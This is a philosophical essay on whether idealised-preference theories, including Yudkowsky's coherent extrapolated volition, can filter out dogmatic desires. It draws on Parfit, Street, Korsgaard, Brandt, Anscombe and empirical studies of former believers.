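Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, imagines an ideally coherent Caligula who, unlike the fanatic, has no ideal. His single policy in life is to make other people suffer as much as possible, and all his judgements and plans fit it. Gibbard was responding to the lectures of Christine Korsgaard, who argues that morality follows from what any reasoning agent is committed to. The example is meant to show that consistency in living does not lead to morality by itself. Behind it is an older idea that Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, takes from G. E. Moore. Two people could agree on every fact of science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not be ignorant, illogical or confused about what the words mean.

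In Parfit's example, which involves no cruelty to others, a man cares about pleasure and pain on every future day except Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but he doesn't care about it beforehand, so he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. Parfit thinks this pattern is plainly irrational, and he uses it to argue that some desires are irrational in themselves, whatever the person believes.

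Parfit's target, which he calls the Deliberative Theory, is very close to the idea of an idealised preference. According to this theory, people have most reason to do what would best achieve what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Its defender may say that nobody who thought clearly would ignore Tuesdays. Parfit asks how the defender knows. If "thinking clearly" excludes such desires by definition, whoever wrote the definition had to decide which desires are irrational, and that "in effect grants the objection". If the claim is a prediction about clear thinkers, it is hard to verify. Even if the prediction came true, a complete theory would still have to include an account of whether the desire was irrational.

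Sharon Street draws the opposite lesson from the same kind of case. As a constructivist, she thinks truths about what people ought to do depend on an idealised process of reasoning, not on facts independent of it. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which a person A has a reason to do something if the judgement that he has it "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". The justification filter makes nearly the same comparison. Street accepts the consequence that a fully coherent Caligula is possible and would have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun.

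Street's paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics" and argues that they look less obviously mistaken when imagined in detail. Chappell's "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) describes two ways Street reads Parfit's case. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. From Wednesday to Monday he schemes to load his pain onto Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the scheme, as if a different person had taken over his body. Comparing his preferences across the week would reveal a conflict. In the second, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Street suggests that he might then be like a monk who stays calm on hot coals, in pain but hardly suffering.

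Chappell thinks the monk changes the example. A man locked in a dungeon with no calendar could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday, so he is tracking a difference in how the pain feels. To remove that difference, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, from a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he takes the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he takes the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

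This is a strong objection to using the monk to defend the Tuesday man, but it does not show that the Tuesday man contradicts himself. Chappell bases the charge of irrationality on intuition about the choice itself, and a man who always chose Tuesday's agony would be consistent. Parfit, Street and Chappell disagree about whether he makes a mistake, but none of them needs to say that he contradicts himself.

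### Smith's unity and Korsgaard's humanity

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) offers a way to deny that Caligula is fully rational. Smith agrees that reasons depend on what people would want if they were fully rational, but he thinks this requires desires that are systematically justifiable, as well as true beliefs and an absence of conflict. A person with many particular desires asks whether a more general desire would explain and support them. If so, the person adds the general desire and may drop particular ones that don't fit. Smith thinks that fully rational people would converge on the same desires this way, and that we ordinarily presuppose this when we talk about reasons. He is optimistic because argument has already helped to settle some moral disputes, such as the one over slavery.

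Unity adds something to consistency, but it favours the wrong people. The five wants that a good filter keeps have no general desire behind them all. The single-minded believer and Caligula each have one general desire that explains everything else they want, and each could make his desires more unified by dropping any stray kindness that remained.

To guarantee convergence, Smith's standard would have to favour some general desires over others because of what they are desires for, and then the content of those desires would produce the convergence. Otherwise convergence is only a prediction, and Parfit's doubts about predicting clear thinkers apply to it. The history of slavery is some evidence for Smith, since many people did change their minds. But the arguments could appeal to sympathies and principles those people already had, and the philosophers' Caligula has no such sympathies or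 principles.

Korsgaard's argument is more ambitious because it starts only from the fact that people act for reasons. On the Kantian view, as Walden describes it, using practical reason commits a person to the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, from which particular duties follow. The version in Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows.

1. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
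2. They find reasons in how they understand themselves, for example as a mother, a cellist or a believer.
3. A person could give up any one of these identities, but without some identity he would have no reason to do anything.
4. He needs one because he is human, a creature that acts on reasons. So if he treats any of his reasons as good, he must treat his own humanity as valuable.
5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. He cannot count his humanity as a source of reasons and refuse to count other people's.

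If this is right, a dogmatist who tramples on other people contradicts himself. His faith gives him reasons only because he endorses it, and his neighbour has the same power to endorse a way of life, so he would have to respect that power in her.

The believer will object to the fourth step. He thinks that God makes the holy day matter, and that his own endorsement only recognises this. He would contradict himself if he also believed that value comes from human endorsement, but that is Korsgaard's theory and he rejects it. Caligula can accept the fourth step and stop there. He values his own power to choose, and he chains the door because he understands that his victim's pain gives her a reason to escape. He denies that it gives him a reason to stop. Korsgaard replies that we cannot hear another person's cry as mere noise, and that to hear it as a cry is already to feel some claim on us.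 That is true of nearly everyone. A man who felt the claim and gave it no weight would be appalling, but it is hard to find a proposition that he both asserts and denies.

G. A. Cohen pressed a similar point in a commentary published with Korsgaard's lectures. His example is a Mafioso who cares little for ordinary morality but lives by a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard grants that the code gives the Mafioso obligations that are in one sense real, but answers that he would give it up if he reflected far enough. That reflection would have to include the last two steps of her argument. Those steps may be correct, and a filter could require respect for everybody's humanity. Its designers should then defend that requirement as a moral principle, because a believer it excludes has good grounds to deny that he failed a test of logic. Walden summarises Street's side of this dispute as the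 view that practical reason as such commits people to hardly anything.

### Redescribing a rule until it fits

Another weakness of such tests is that their results depend on how a person describes what he is doing. Kant asks whether a person could will his maxim, the principle on which he acts, as a law for everyone. In one of his examples, a man borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the man couldn't get his loan by making one, so his maxim fails. But suppose he describes it more narrowly, so that it allows a false promise only from someone with red hair and eleven toes who needs forty pounds on a Thursday. As a universal law this would do no harm to lending, because hardly anyone would qualify.

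Elizabeth Anscombe complained in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) that Kant's test is useless without a rule for which descriptions of an act are relevant. Hare's test has the same gap. It covers situations that are alike in the relevant respects, and a commenter on Chappell's essay about Hare observes that the fanatic can dispute which respects are relevant.

Kantians usually answer that the test applies to the principle a person actually acts on. The borrower would have lied on a dry Friday too, so the weather and the toes are not part of his maxim. This is a fair answer to a cheat, but it is less useful against a sincere believer whose scripture reserves the priesthood for the men of one family. He does act on a principle that mentions sex and descent, and he would keep to it if he were born outside the family. The test can fault his principle only with the added premise that sex and descent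 are irrelevant to who may be a priest. Many people would accept that premise, but it does not follow from universalising his principle.

Redescription can also rescue circular preferences. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because heights frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Maurice denies that his preferences are circular. He says that staying at home when the alternative was Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. If anyone may always distinguish outcomes in this way, transitivity rules out nothing. Broome concludes that rationality itself must limit which differences can justify a preference. Cowardice may be a good enough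 difference, but a believer and his critics would disagree about whether an elder's order is one too.

### Conflicts and how a dogmatist repairs them

Real dogmatists are seldom as consistent as Caligula, and the check does find contradictions in their beliefs. In September 1939 Harry Pollitt, who led the British Communist Party, published a pamphlet supporting the war against Hitler. Within weeks Moscow made it known that the war was imperialist and that workers should oppose it, and the party removed Pollitt from his post. A member who believed both that the war was just and that the party under Moscow's guidance was always right now had a contradiction, which he could remove by giving up either belief. Pollitt soon publicly accepted the new line.

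The check does not show such a person which belief to give up. People rarely start out neutral, and a dogmatist has usually settled on his conclusion before he starts to reason. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose work Gibbard discusses, compares people in moral argument to lawyers who reason towards a conclusion fixed in advance.

Something similar happens with wants. Suppose that a man's church orders its members to shun anyone who leaves, and his daughter leaves. He tells the elders that, all things considered, he prefers to have no contact with her, but when she telephones, he prefers to talk to her. He has reversed his preference between the same two options, so under the filter he must resolve the conflict. An outsider would hope that he does so by giving up the shunning.

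Street has a rule for conflicts like this one. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* reports the example of a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to lead a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. The judgement about a long life wins because it is more deeply hers, meaning that it supports and draws support from a great many other things she thinks she has reason to do. The rule gives the sensible answer about the chili, but it may well favour the church in the father's case. His faith supports his marriage, his friendships, how he spends his Sundays and what he expects after death. His wish to talk to his daughter is strong, but it may support much less of the rest of his life.

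People who become more consistent also tend to keep preferences close to the ones they started with. AI Impacts predicts this of any agent with preferences. Its example is a creature that can't decide whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. The creature will probably settle on a figure in between, and is unlikely to discover an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. The same work argues that consistency makes an agent more effective, because someone who sometimes pushes for a thing and sometimes against it wastes much of the effort. So when a person's strongest commitment is a harsh doctrine, their inconsistency can protect other people.

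Ambivalence may also be the right response to the father's situation. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett define ambivalence as unresolved inconsistent desire and argue that it is sometimes appropriate. A father who can neither defy his church nor stop wanting to hear from his daughter may be responding better to what matters than one who has settled the question. The filter requires him to settle it. If he does so by training himself not to want her calls, his wants no longer include love of his child, which a good filter was supposed to keep, and his preference for shunning her passes the check.

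## What correcting false beliefs removes and what survives

The father who trained himself not to want his daughter's calls did so because he believed that God requires the faithful to shun anyone who leaves. Theories of idealised preference don't have to accept that belief, because they ask what people would want if they knew the facts. If God never required this, the father has much to gain from finding out. Correcting false beliefs may therefore be a way to deal with dogma without a test of reasons.

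1. Dogmatic commitments rest on factual claims, such as that God dictated a certain book or that the party understands the laws of history.
2. Idealisation replaces a person's false beliefs with true ones.
3. A want that rests on a false belief disappears along with the belief.
4. Dogma that rests on falsehood therefore drops out of idealised preferences, and nobody has to draw up a list of forbidden doctrines.

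The third step holds for instrumental wants, such as the wish to give a sick sister penicillin. But in the simple model behind that example, facts cannot change a terminal want, so if a believer wants the shops closed for its own sake, correcting his false beliefs will not remove that want. Real people are more complicated than the model, and losing a belief may well change what they want for its own sake. How often this happens, and to which wants, is a question for psychology.

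### Advice for the other side's programmers

Yudkowsky tested this hope on a hard case in 2004, because people kept asking him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers built a superintelligent AI. His first answer was that they would get the engineering wrong and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagined programmers who share all of al-Qaeda's morals, and would destroy Israel and keep women subordinate to men, but who are also careful scientists. They are afraid of ruining the future of Islam through a mistake they cannot see.

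One of them asks the others to suppose that an atheistic American Jew were building the AI instead, and to work out what advice would stop even him from ruining the future. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it says, but he would never take that advice. They need advice general enough to rescue a person from his deepest errors, which they could recommend to him on the ground that he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky, who puts himself in the atheist's place, thinks they would tell the atheist not to trust his present self, but to ask what he would want under the four conditions of CEV. They would prefer the AI to consult only Muslims, but he would refuse, so they would tell him to have it consult the whole world.

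Each side can accept this procedure because each expects the facts to favour it. The programmers know that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would want the extrapolation to go far enough beyond what people would readily agree to now for everyone to see the light of Islam. Yudkowsky suspects a different result, and says he would not want them to peek at the outcome, discover that "we'll all end up as atheists" and be tempted to meddle. Getting enemies to agree on a procedure is an achievement, but at least one side has agreed because it is mistaken about the result.

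The argument doesn't assume that the religion is false. If Islam is true, people who knew more would know that too, and the atheist's beliefs would be the ones corrected. But this reply assumes that more information and better thinking can lead people to religious truth. Some believers hold that faith is a gift of grace, and on their view a simulated person could reason perfectly from all the evidence and still not come to believe. The reply also assumes that people who know the truth will want the right things. In *Paradise Lost*, Satan has no doubt that God exists and still refuses to serve him. If knowing that a doctrine is true doesn't guarantee wanting what it commands, then a person who learns that it is false could presumably still want what it commands.

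*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on what fanatical movements could do to humanity's future, raises a more practical objection. Yudkowsky supposes that nobody could solve the technical problem without humility, so his programmers are humble. But a real group could steal the technology or adapt somebody else's, and fanatical regimes have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming any more open to correction.

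In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject a view of society that they see behind hopes like Yudkowsky's, that everyone's better self shares one deep objective and disagreement comes from misunderstanding. They think societies function despite differences that "cannot be argued away". Each account probably fits some disputes. The believer's quarrel with his neighbours over the shops could be either kind, depending on which of his wants would survive if he lost his faith.

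### Wants that outlast the belief behind them

Suppose the believer becomes convinced that his scripture is an entirely human work. If he wanted to do whatever God commands, he may keep that want, but he no longer has any commands to follow. If he wanted to do whatever the book commands, and had no further reason for obeying it, the discovery makes no difference, because the command to close his shop is still in the text. A content want for closed shops also survives. If he acted out of love for God, he may grieve for someone he now thinks never existed.

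A want that began with a belief may no longer depend on it. In the 1930s the psychologist Gordon Allport gave the example of a sailor who came to love the sea while earning his living on it. The sailor is now a rich banker, but he longs for the sea as much as ever. Allport called such motives "functionally autonomous". The custom of eating carp at Christmas has a similar history. Catholics ate fish on Christmas Eve because the Church made it a day of abstinence from meat, and plenty of families who have forgotten the rule, or never believed in it, would be upset to eat anything else.

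A single want can also have parts of both kinds. Let *p* be the believer's probability that God commands closure. Suppose closed shops are worth 1 to him for their own sake and another 9 if God commands them, while open shops are worth 3 for the convenience. The expected value of closure is then 1 + 9*p*. He votes to close the shops at *p* = 0.999, where closure is worth 9.991, and to open them at *p* = 0.001, where it is worth 1.009. His vote changes where 1 + 9*p* = 3, at *p* ≈ 0.22. Correction has changed his vote without removing his liking for a quiet holy day, which would still carry some weight in a procedure that counted how strongly people want things.

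The hopeful argument could therefore succeed in practice even if its third step is too strong. That depends on how much of a typical dogmatic desire doesn't rest on false beliefs, and on whether that part would fade if the person thought about the facts for long enough.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt uses this kind of fading to define rational desire. He calls a desire rational if it would survive, or would arise from, "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible, at the moments when it bears on the desire. Nobody praises or scolds the person, and nobody with prestige tells them what to conclude. Brandt describes the process as "value-free reflection".

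Brandt expected this to work because he thought people acquire many desires by association, much as they come to fear dogs. Suppose a girl's parents slap her whenever she dances and tell her that God hates dancing. As an adult she no longer believes this, but she still feels sick at weddings. Each time the feeling comes, she pictures clearly who slapped her and why, and notices that nobody on the dance floor is being harmed. If her aversion fades after enough repetitions, it was irrational in Brandt's sense. Besides false belief, he listed several other sources of such mistakes, including attitudes that a culture passes on without support from experience, generalisation from an untypical case, and early deprivation, which can leave people craving money or affection long after they have plenty.

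Brandt's therapy works better against restated doctrine than simple fact-correction does, because it can weaken a terminal want. It might loosen the believer's attachment to closure even if he still calls closure an end in itself. Brandt also limits the information used to what the science of the day and publicly accessible evidence support. This excludes private revelation, even if genuine, so his procedure is less neutral between the believer and the atheist than Yudkowsky's.

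Brandt accepted the awkward consequence that a desire is not irrational, by his definition, if it will not fade, since facts and logic have already influenced it as much as they can. If a man raised in a hateful sect thinks vividly every day for years about the people he was taught to loathe, and still loathes them as much as before, his hatred is not irrational by this definition.

In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper objects that Brandt promised to separate rational desires from irrational ones but instead separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. Piper distinguishes two readings of the test. On the "democratic" reading, which is Brandt's, any desire that survives is rational, whatever the reason it survives. On the "elite" reading, a desire survives because the person recognises, with the facts in front of him, that it is rational. The elite reading would exclude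 the sectarian's hatred if it survives only because his upbringing was so thorough. But this reading requires an independent account of what makes a desire rational. Parfit had made much the same point to people who thought that no one thinking clearly would be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

The democratic reading can also reject desires that a good filter would keep. A man who plants roses on his friend's grave might picture, every evening and in full detail, that she will never see them, and he might give up after a month. Whether a desire survives repeated exposure to the facts depends partly on how early and how strongly the person learned it, and a strict religious childhood probably instils desires earlier and more strongly than a promise between adults does.

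### An atheist who wants hell

In 2010 a participant in an online debate about CEV, writing as Roko, used much the same worry to argue against including everyone. He thought better information would remove a religion's false factual claims, but he saw no reason why it would also remove the religion's evaluations, such as that unbelievers ought to go to hell. Nor did he see how more facts would stop people from wanting revenge.

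Others gave him some reasons. One argued that people who learn why evolution would have produced a taste for revenge tend to feel its pull less and come to see that they can choose whether to keep it. What it is like to be hurt is also a fact, and someone who fully knew it might lose the wish to hurt anyone. (Hare had hoped that the same kind of knowledge would cure his fanatic.) The most telling reply appealed to ordinary experience. People who stop believing in a religion seldom keep the values that went with it, and few atheists think that Christians or other atheists should burn in hell.

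Another participant answered that this proves less than it seems to, because opinions come in packages and people who leave one group usually adopt another's. He had known an agnostic whom campaigners asked to help the pro-abortion cause because she favoured animal rights. She told them that one opinion did not imply the other. If people who leave a religion drop its harsh values because their new friends find those values repellent, an extrapolation that only added facts might leave the values in place.

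Yudkowsky thought people had something better in them for an extrapolation to find. But he allowed for the worst case, in which every reasonable extrapolation of a fundamentalist produces an atheist who still wants others to burn. For that case he proposed an extra test, based on whether the person would respect the wishes of someone who respected their own.

### People who have left a religion

Psychologists can check, at least roughly, the claim that people seldom keep the values of a faith they have left. They call what persists "religious residue". In *Religious residue*, Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2021) compared people who are religious now, people who used to be and people who never were. The first study had 3,071 participants in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of them formerly religious. Emma Young reports in *People who have lost their religion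 show “residues” of religious past* (2020) that current believers scored highest on measures such as how helpful they thought they were and whether they wanted everyone in a group to do well, followed by former believers and then people who had never believed.

The second study, of 1,626 people, measured behaviour. Participants could give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children, and former believers gave less than current believers but more than people who had never been religious. Participants could also volunteer for extra minutes of survey work, but former believers did not volunteer more than the never religious. Young points out that participants first answered questions about their religious identity, which may have reminded current and former believers of how religious people are supposed to behave. Van Tongeren thinks this unlikely because they answered so many other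 questions.

That problem matters less in the third study, which used annual surveys of New Zealand voters from 2009 to 2017, covering 31,604 people in all. In any given year, people were much more likely to lose their religion but keep volunteering than to give up both. Young remarks that anybody who volunteers may come to see volunteering as part of who they are, whether or not they ever believed.

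Values closer to dogma also linger. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) measured how far people endorse five "moral foundations", a standard list that includes respect for authority and purity as well as care and fairness. In samples of 312 and 957 people, former believers again fell between current believers and people who had never been religious. A study that surveyed 2,071 adolescents and young adults four times also found a religious residue among former believers, but suggested that it may fade with time. Research by the sociologist Philip Schwadel, described in University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *‘Residue effect’*, found that former believers, especially former evangelicals, still value security, conformity and tradition. They also valued pleasure, achievement and making their own choices more than people who had never been religious did, perhaps because these were new freedoms.

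Politics shows a different pattern. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combined eight samples totalling 11,017 people from three countries. Former believers were more liberal than current believers and, in the pooled adult samples, more liberal than people who had never been religious. One of the studies that followed young people over time found that leaving religion predicted becoming more liberal. If correcting a false belief only cancelled its effects, former believers should be about as liberal as people who never held it. Their greater liberalism looks more like a reaction against the old group, or the adoption of a new group's set of views, as the participant in the 2010 debate suspected.

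The staircase is some evidence that Roko was right about values in general, but the political results suggest that he was too pessimistic about laws. A man who left his church might keep the holy day quiet at home and still vote to let everyone else shop. But religious behaviour that persists after someone leaves a religion need not reflect a terminal want. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away*, Van Tongeren attributes the residue to a way of thinking that is hard to shake off, habits, and a social circle that still includes believers. Some of his friends who are no longer religious still pause before a meal, as if someone were about to say a blessing, though they may not want one.

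A false belief can survive the loss of the belief that supported it. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *To Hell With the Devil*, studied 925 people and found that former believers were more inclined to believe in hell and the devil than people who had never been religious, and that some did so without believing in God. Interviews in *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* describe intense fear during the first phase of leaving, and one young person could not shake the idea that leaving the Church meant going to hell. A thorough idealisation would correct the belief in hell along with the belief in God, leaving less to sustain the fear.

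All this research is further limited as evidence about idealisation because people don't leave a religion only when they learn that it is false. They also leave because they marry out, quarrel with a priest or come to hate what their church wants them to want. In that last case, their desires changed before they left. Former believers may be a poor guide to the people whom an idealisation would have to change the most, who have never felt any inclination to leave.

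### Creating hell if there is none

A survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, comes closer to the case of the atheist who wants others to burn. One item asked respondents to suppose that hell did not exist and to rate the statement that "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". This is almost the experiment needed to test the hopeful argument, because it removes the factual claim and checks whether people still want hell.

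The researchers counted people who rated their agreement with the statement at least 5 out of 7, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Two similar statements were about a man-made system of endless punishment, one on whether the participant would create it and the other on whether the world should have it. The percentages below are the shares who met all three conditions, with the range across the countries in each group.

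| Statement | US, UK, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If there were no hell, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create a system of endless pain for the deserving | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

The Chinese and British samples come from countries where most people are atheists or agnostics, so wanting endless punishment does not seem to require a belief in God. Agreement with the hell statement correlated at about 0.32 with dogmatism (the view that some sources provide absolute truth and should never be doubted) and at 0.25 with a measure of sadism.

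These figures should be treated with considerable caution. Only 1,084 people, about a third, remained after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, did not claim to have answered honestly, gave no valid age, or gave estimates totalling more than 110 per cent when asked what share of people deserve extremely happy lives and what share deserve unbearable pain forever. In Pakistan only 13 per cent of the sample remained. Of those, 51 per cent agreed with the hell statement, 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. The drop from 51 to 10.5 per cent suggests that many people were not reporting a settled wish. The samples came from online panels and do not represent their countries, and the meaning of the statements may have changed in translation. The essay itself suggests that hurried participants may have treated the question as a chance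 to express disapproval of evil people.

The survey also doesn't separate terminal wants from instrumental ones. Someone who thinks the threat of hell keeps people honest wants it as a deterrent, and might drop the idea if they learned that it deters nobody. Others would change their minds if they understood their own religion better, because Christianity and Islam reserve the judgement of souls for God and most believers would think a man-made hell blasphemous. Still, some of the people in the table probably do want evildoers' suffering for its own sake. I think the survey is decent evidence that such people exist in several cultures, but very weak evidence of how many there are.

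### The believer who does not want to know

So far the believer has been willing to learn, or at least has not objected, but many believers would object. In surveys cited by *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, about 30 per cent of Americans say they would keep their religious beliefs where science conflicts with them, and over 90 per cent of Pakistanis agree that religion is always right in such conflicts. The essay argues that a fanatic's strongest desire is often to see his beliefs vindicated. If he became more the person he wished he were, he might become more devout and less willing to doubt.

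His refusal may itself depend on a belief that more knowledge could correct. He may think study is pointless because he already has the truth, or dangerous because clever people will mislead him. The essay suggests telling such a man that if he is right, knowing more can only confirm it. It adds that fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into what they already think.

Yudkowsky describes a man, Fred, who insists that a diamond is in box A and refuses to consider box B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong. Yet Fred would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls his wishes muddled, because he cares where the diamond is but won't let anybody look. A believer who would be devastated to learn that he had served a false god is in the same position. He wants to serve the true god, and correcting his belief furthers that wish.

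Another believer may say that he would rather live and die faithful to an error than discover it. His desire not to reconsider is terminal, and it is neither confused nor contradicted by any fact about the scripture. Two of CEV's conditions conflict in his case. One is that people know more. The other is that the extrapolation use only the desires and traits that the person would want it to use, and this man does not want it to use his curiosity or his capacity for doubt. The result depends on which condition the AI applies first. If it asks the man as he is now, he keeps his faith. If it first asks what he would want after learning the truth, he may well be glad to have lost it.

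His informed self's gratitude only weakly justifies the second order. People who have been successfully indoctrinated are usually grateful too, and the believer could propose an extrapolation in which the atheist first spends twenty years in a monastery. The designers can prefer the version with more knowledge only if they hold that knowledge improves judgement in a way that years of devotion do not. That seems right to me, but they would be relying on their own view of good judgement, which the man does not share.

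They also can't dismiss every desire not to reconsider as dogmatic. A recovering alcoholic has good reason not to reconsider every evening whether to drink, and a mother does not want to investigate whether some other child deserves her love more than her son does. A good filter keeps desires like hers, which are valuable partly because the people who have them do not hold them open to review.

It also matters how the results of the idealisation are used. An AI could work out, without telling the believer anything, what he would want if he knew more, and he could keep his faith and his peace of mind. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* imagines the ruler of a theocracy in 2040 who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands. To correct his beliefs, an AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. The essay raises the possibility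 that an AI devoted to his interests would instead spare him this and remake the world to match his beliefs.

Sparing him the truth might be kind, but remaking the world would put everyone else under a doctrine he had refused to check. The same is true, on a small scale, of the believer and the shops. If he wants to keep a holy day at home and never ask whether God commanded it, respecting that wish harms nobody else. But when he votes to close his neighbours' shops because he believes God commanded it, they have an interest in whether God did, and his wish not to find out gives them no reason to go without the answer.

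## Requiring a want to say what is good about its object

A believer who has learned the facts may still want the shops closed for its own sake, and the filter doesn't require him to give a further reason. Several philosophers doubt that a bare want gives anyone a reason to act, even the person who has it. If they are right, the interviewer should respond to "I just want it" by asking what is good about closed shops.

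### A saucer of mud and a man who turns on radios

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, though he has no use for it. She thinks nobody could understand him yet. If he explained that the smell reminds him of the river where he learned to swim, we would understand him, because he would have told us what he finds good about mud. Anscombe calls an answer of this kind a desirability characterisation. The idea draws on a medieval maxim that whatever people desire, they desire as good in some respect.

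Such an answer need not name a further end, so asking for it does not restart the endless series of reasons that Hume thought impossible. Hume's man could not say why he hates pain, but "it hurts" already describes what is bad about it. Not every description will do. A person may be wrong to think that the thing he wants has a certain good feature, but the feature itself "must really be one of the many forms of good", as Anscombe says in a phrase quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009). Someone who drinks seawater for his health meets this condition because health is a good, even though he is mistaken about seawater.

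Warren Quinn (1993) describes a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that he isn't acting by reflex, since he will enter a room because he thinks there are radios in it, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives. Quinn concluded that the man's condition may explain what he does but "does not make the act sensible". Smithies and Weiss support this conclusion by arguing that a person has a reason to do something only if he could rationally conclude, by reflecting, that he has one. When the man reflects, he finds that he doesn't enjoy turning radios on and that it does nobody any good, and he knows about the habit only from watching himself.

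Scanlon (1998) argues in *What we owe to each other* that desires do not provide reasons. He describes belief, fear and intention as judgment-sensitive attitudes, which an ideally rational person would form when they judged that there was sufficient reason for them and lose when they judged that there wasn't. Hunger is not judgment-sensitive, because it persists whatever the hungry person thinks of it. In the sense of desire that interests Scanlon most, a person who desires something finds their attention drawn repeatedly to features that seem to count in its favour. A man can be drawn to a new computer in this way and still judge that he has no good reason to buy it. His being drawn to the computer's features does not give him a reason, though the features themselves might.

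This is also an objection to theories of idealised preference. As a review of Scanlon in The New York Review of Books explains, facts about what somebody would want if fully informed describe how he would be motivated, but not how he should be. On Scanlon's view, the believer who says "I just want it" is reporting that something seems to him to favour closing the shops, so the interviewer can reasonably ask what that is.

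### Wants that need no defence

Hume would have rejected the demand that people say what is good about the things they want. He thought we use reason to find out what is true and how to get what we want, but that it gives us no grounds for criticising a want that rests on no mistake. Lenman (2005) defends a modern version of this view against both Anscombe and Quinn in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*.

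Lenman thinks that Anscombe confuses failing to understand what someone wants with failing to understand why anyone would want it. A man who says "I want a fish" means that he wants to eat one if he is in a restaurant, and to catch one if he is sitting on a riverbank with a rod. Listeners fill in the rest because they know what people usually want from fish. They can't do this with mud. But if the man says that he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, his words make sense. Listeners know exactly what he wants, which is why they conclude that he is weird.

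In the radio case, Lenman thinks it is a mistake to examine one want on its own. Most people who turn on a radio want to hear music because they enjoy it. They would regret a life without enjoyment, and they know that others tend to dislike joyless company. In his view, reasons are how a large, stable pattern of wants looks to the person who has it. A creature that only wanted to eat plankton would probably never form the idea of a reason.

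This reply helps the believer. His want to keep the holy day is connected to what he cooks, which songs he knows, whom he married and how he remembers his father, so it is very unlike the urge to turn on radios. If a want is a reason when it has enough other wants around it, then his is already a reason, and he doesn't need to say what is good about keeping the day.

Smithies and Weiss think instead that the radio man lacks a feeling of attraction, and that desires give people reasons only because they are dispositions to feel attracted to things. The cellist who loves Bach and the convert who has come to love the holy day both feel attracted to what they love. According to Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams objected to the medieval maxim itself because it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting a thing to thinking it good. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the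 Adesirable*, takes a position in between. She accepts limits on what human beings can intelligibly desire, but denies that they always desire what seems good to them.

Quinn's verdict on the radio man is hard to reject, but the example is fairly weak support for a rule about what people must be able to say. The man takes no pleasure in what he does, sees no point in it and has no other want that it serves, so the example cannot show which of these he most needs. A person may have a good reason and be unable to put it into words.

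### Four answers about the holy day

The filter's designer might still add the condition that a terminal want counts only if its holder can say what is good about its object. The believer could finish the sentence "I want..." in four ways, and each leads to a different conversation.

| What he wants for its own sake | What he says is good about it | What the interviewer has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
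| Shops closed on this day | "Nothing in particular." | Nothing, because the want fails |
| Shops closed on this day | "The day is holy." | Whether holiness is a form of good |
| To do whatever scripture commands | "Obedience is humble." | Whether humility is good when it has no limits |
| To be a faithful person | "Faithfulness is a virtue." | Whether it is a virtue whatever one is faithful to |
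| To show his love for God | "I am grateful to be alive." | Whether gratitude is good if nobody gave him his life |

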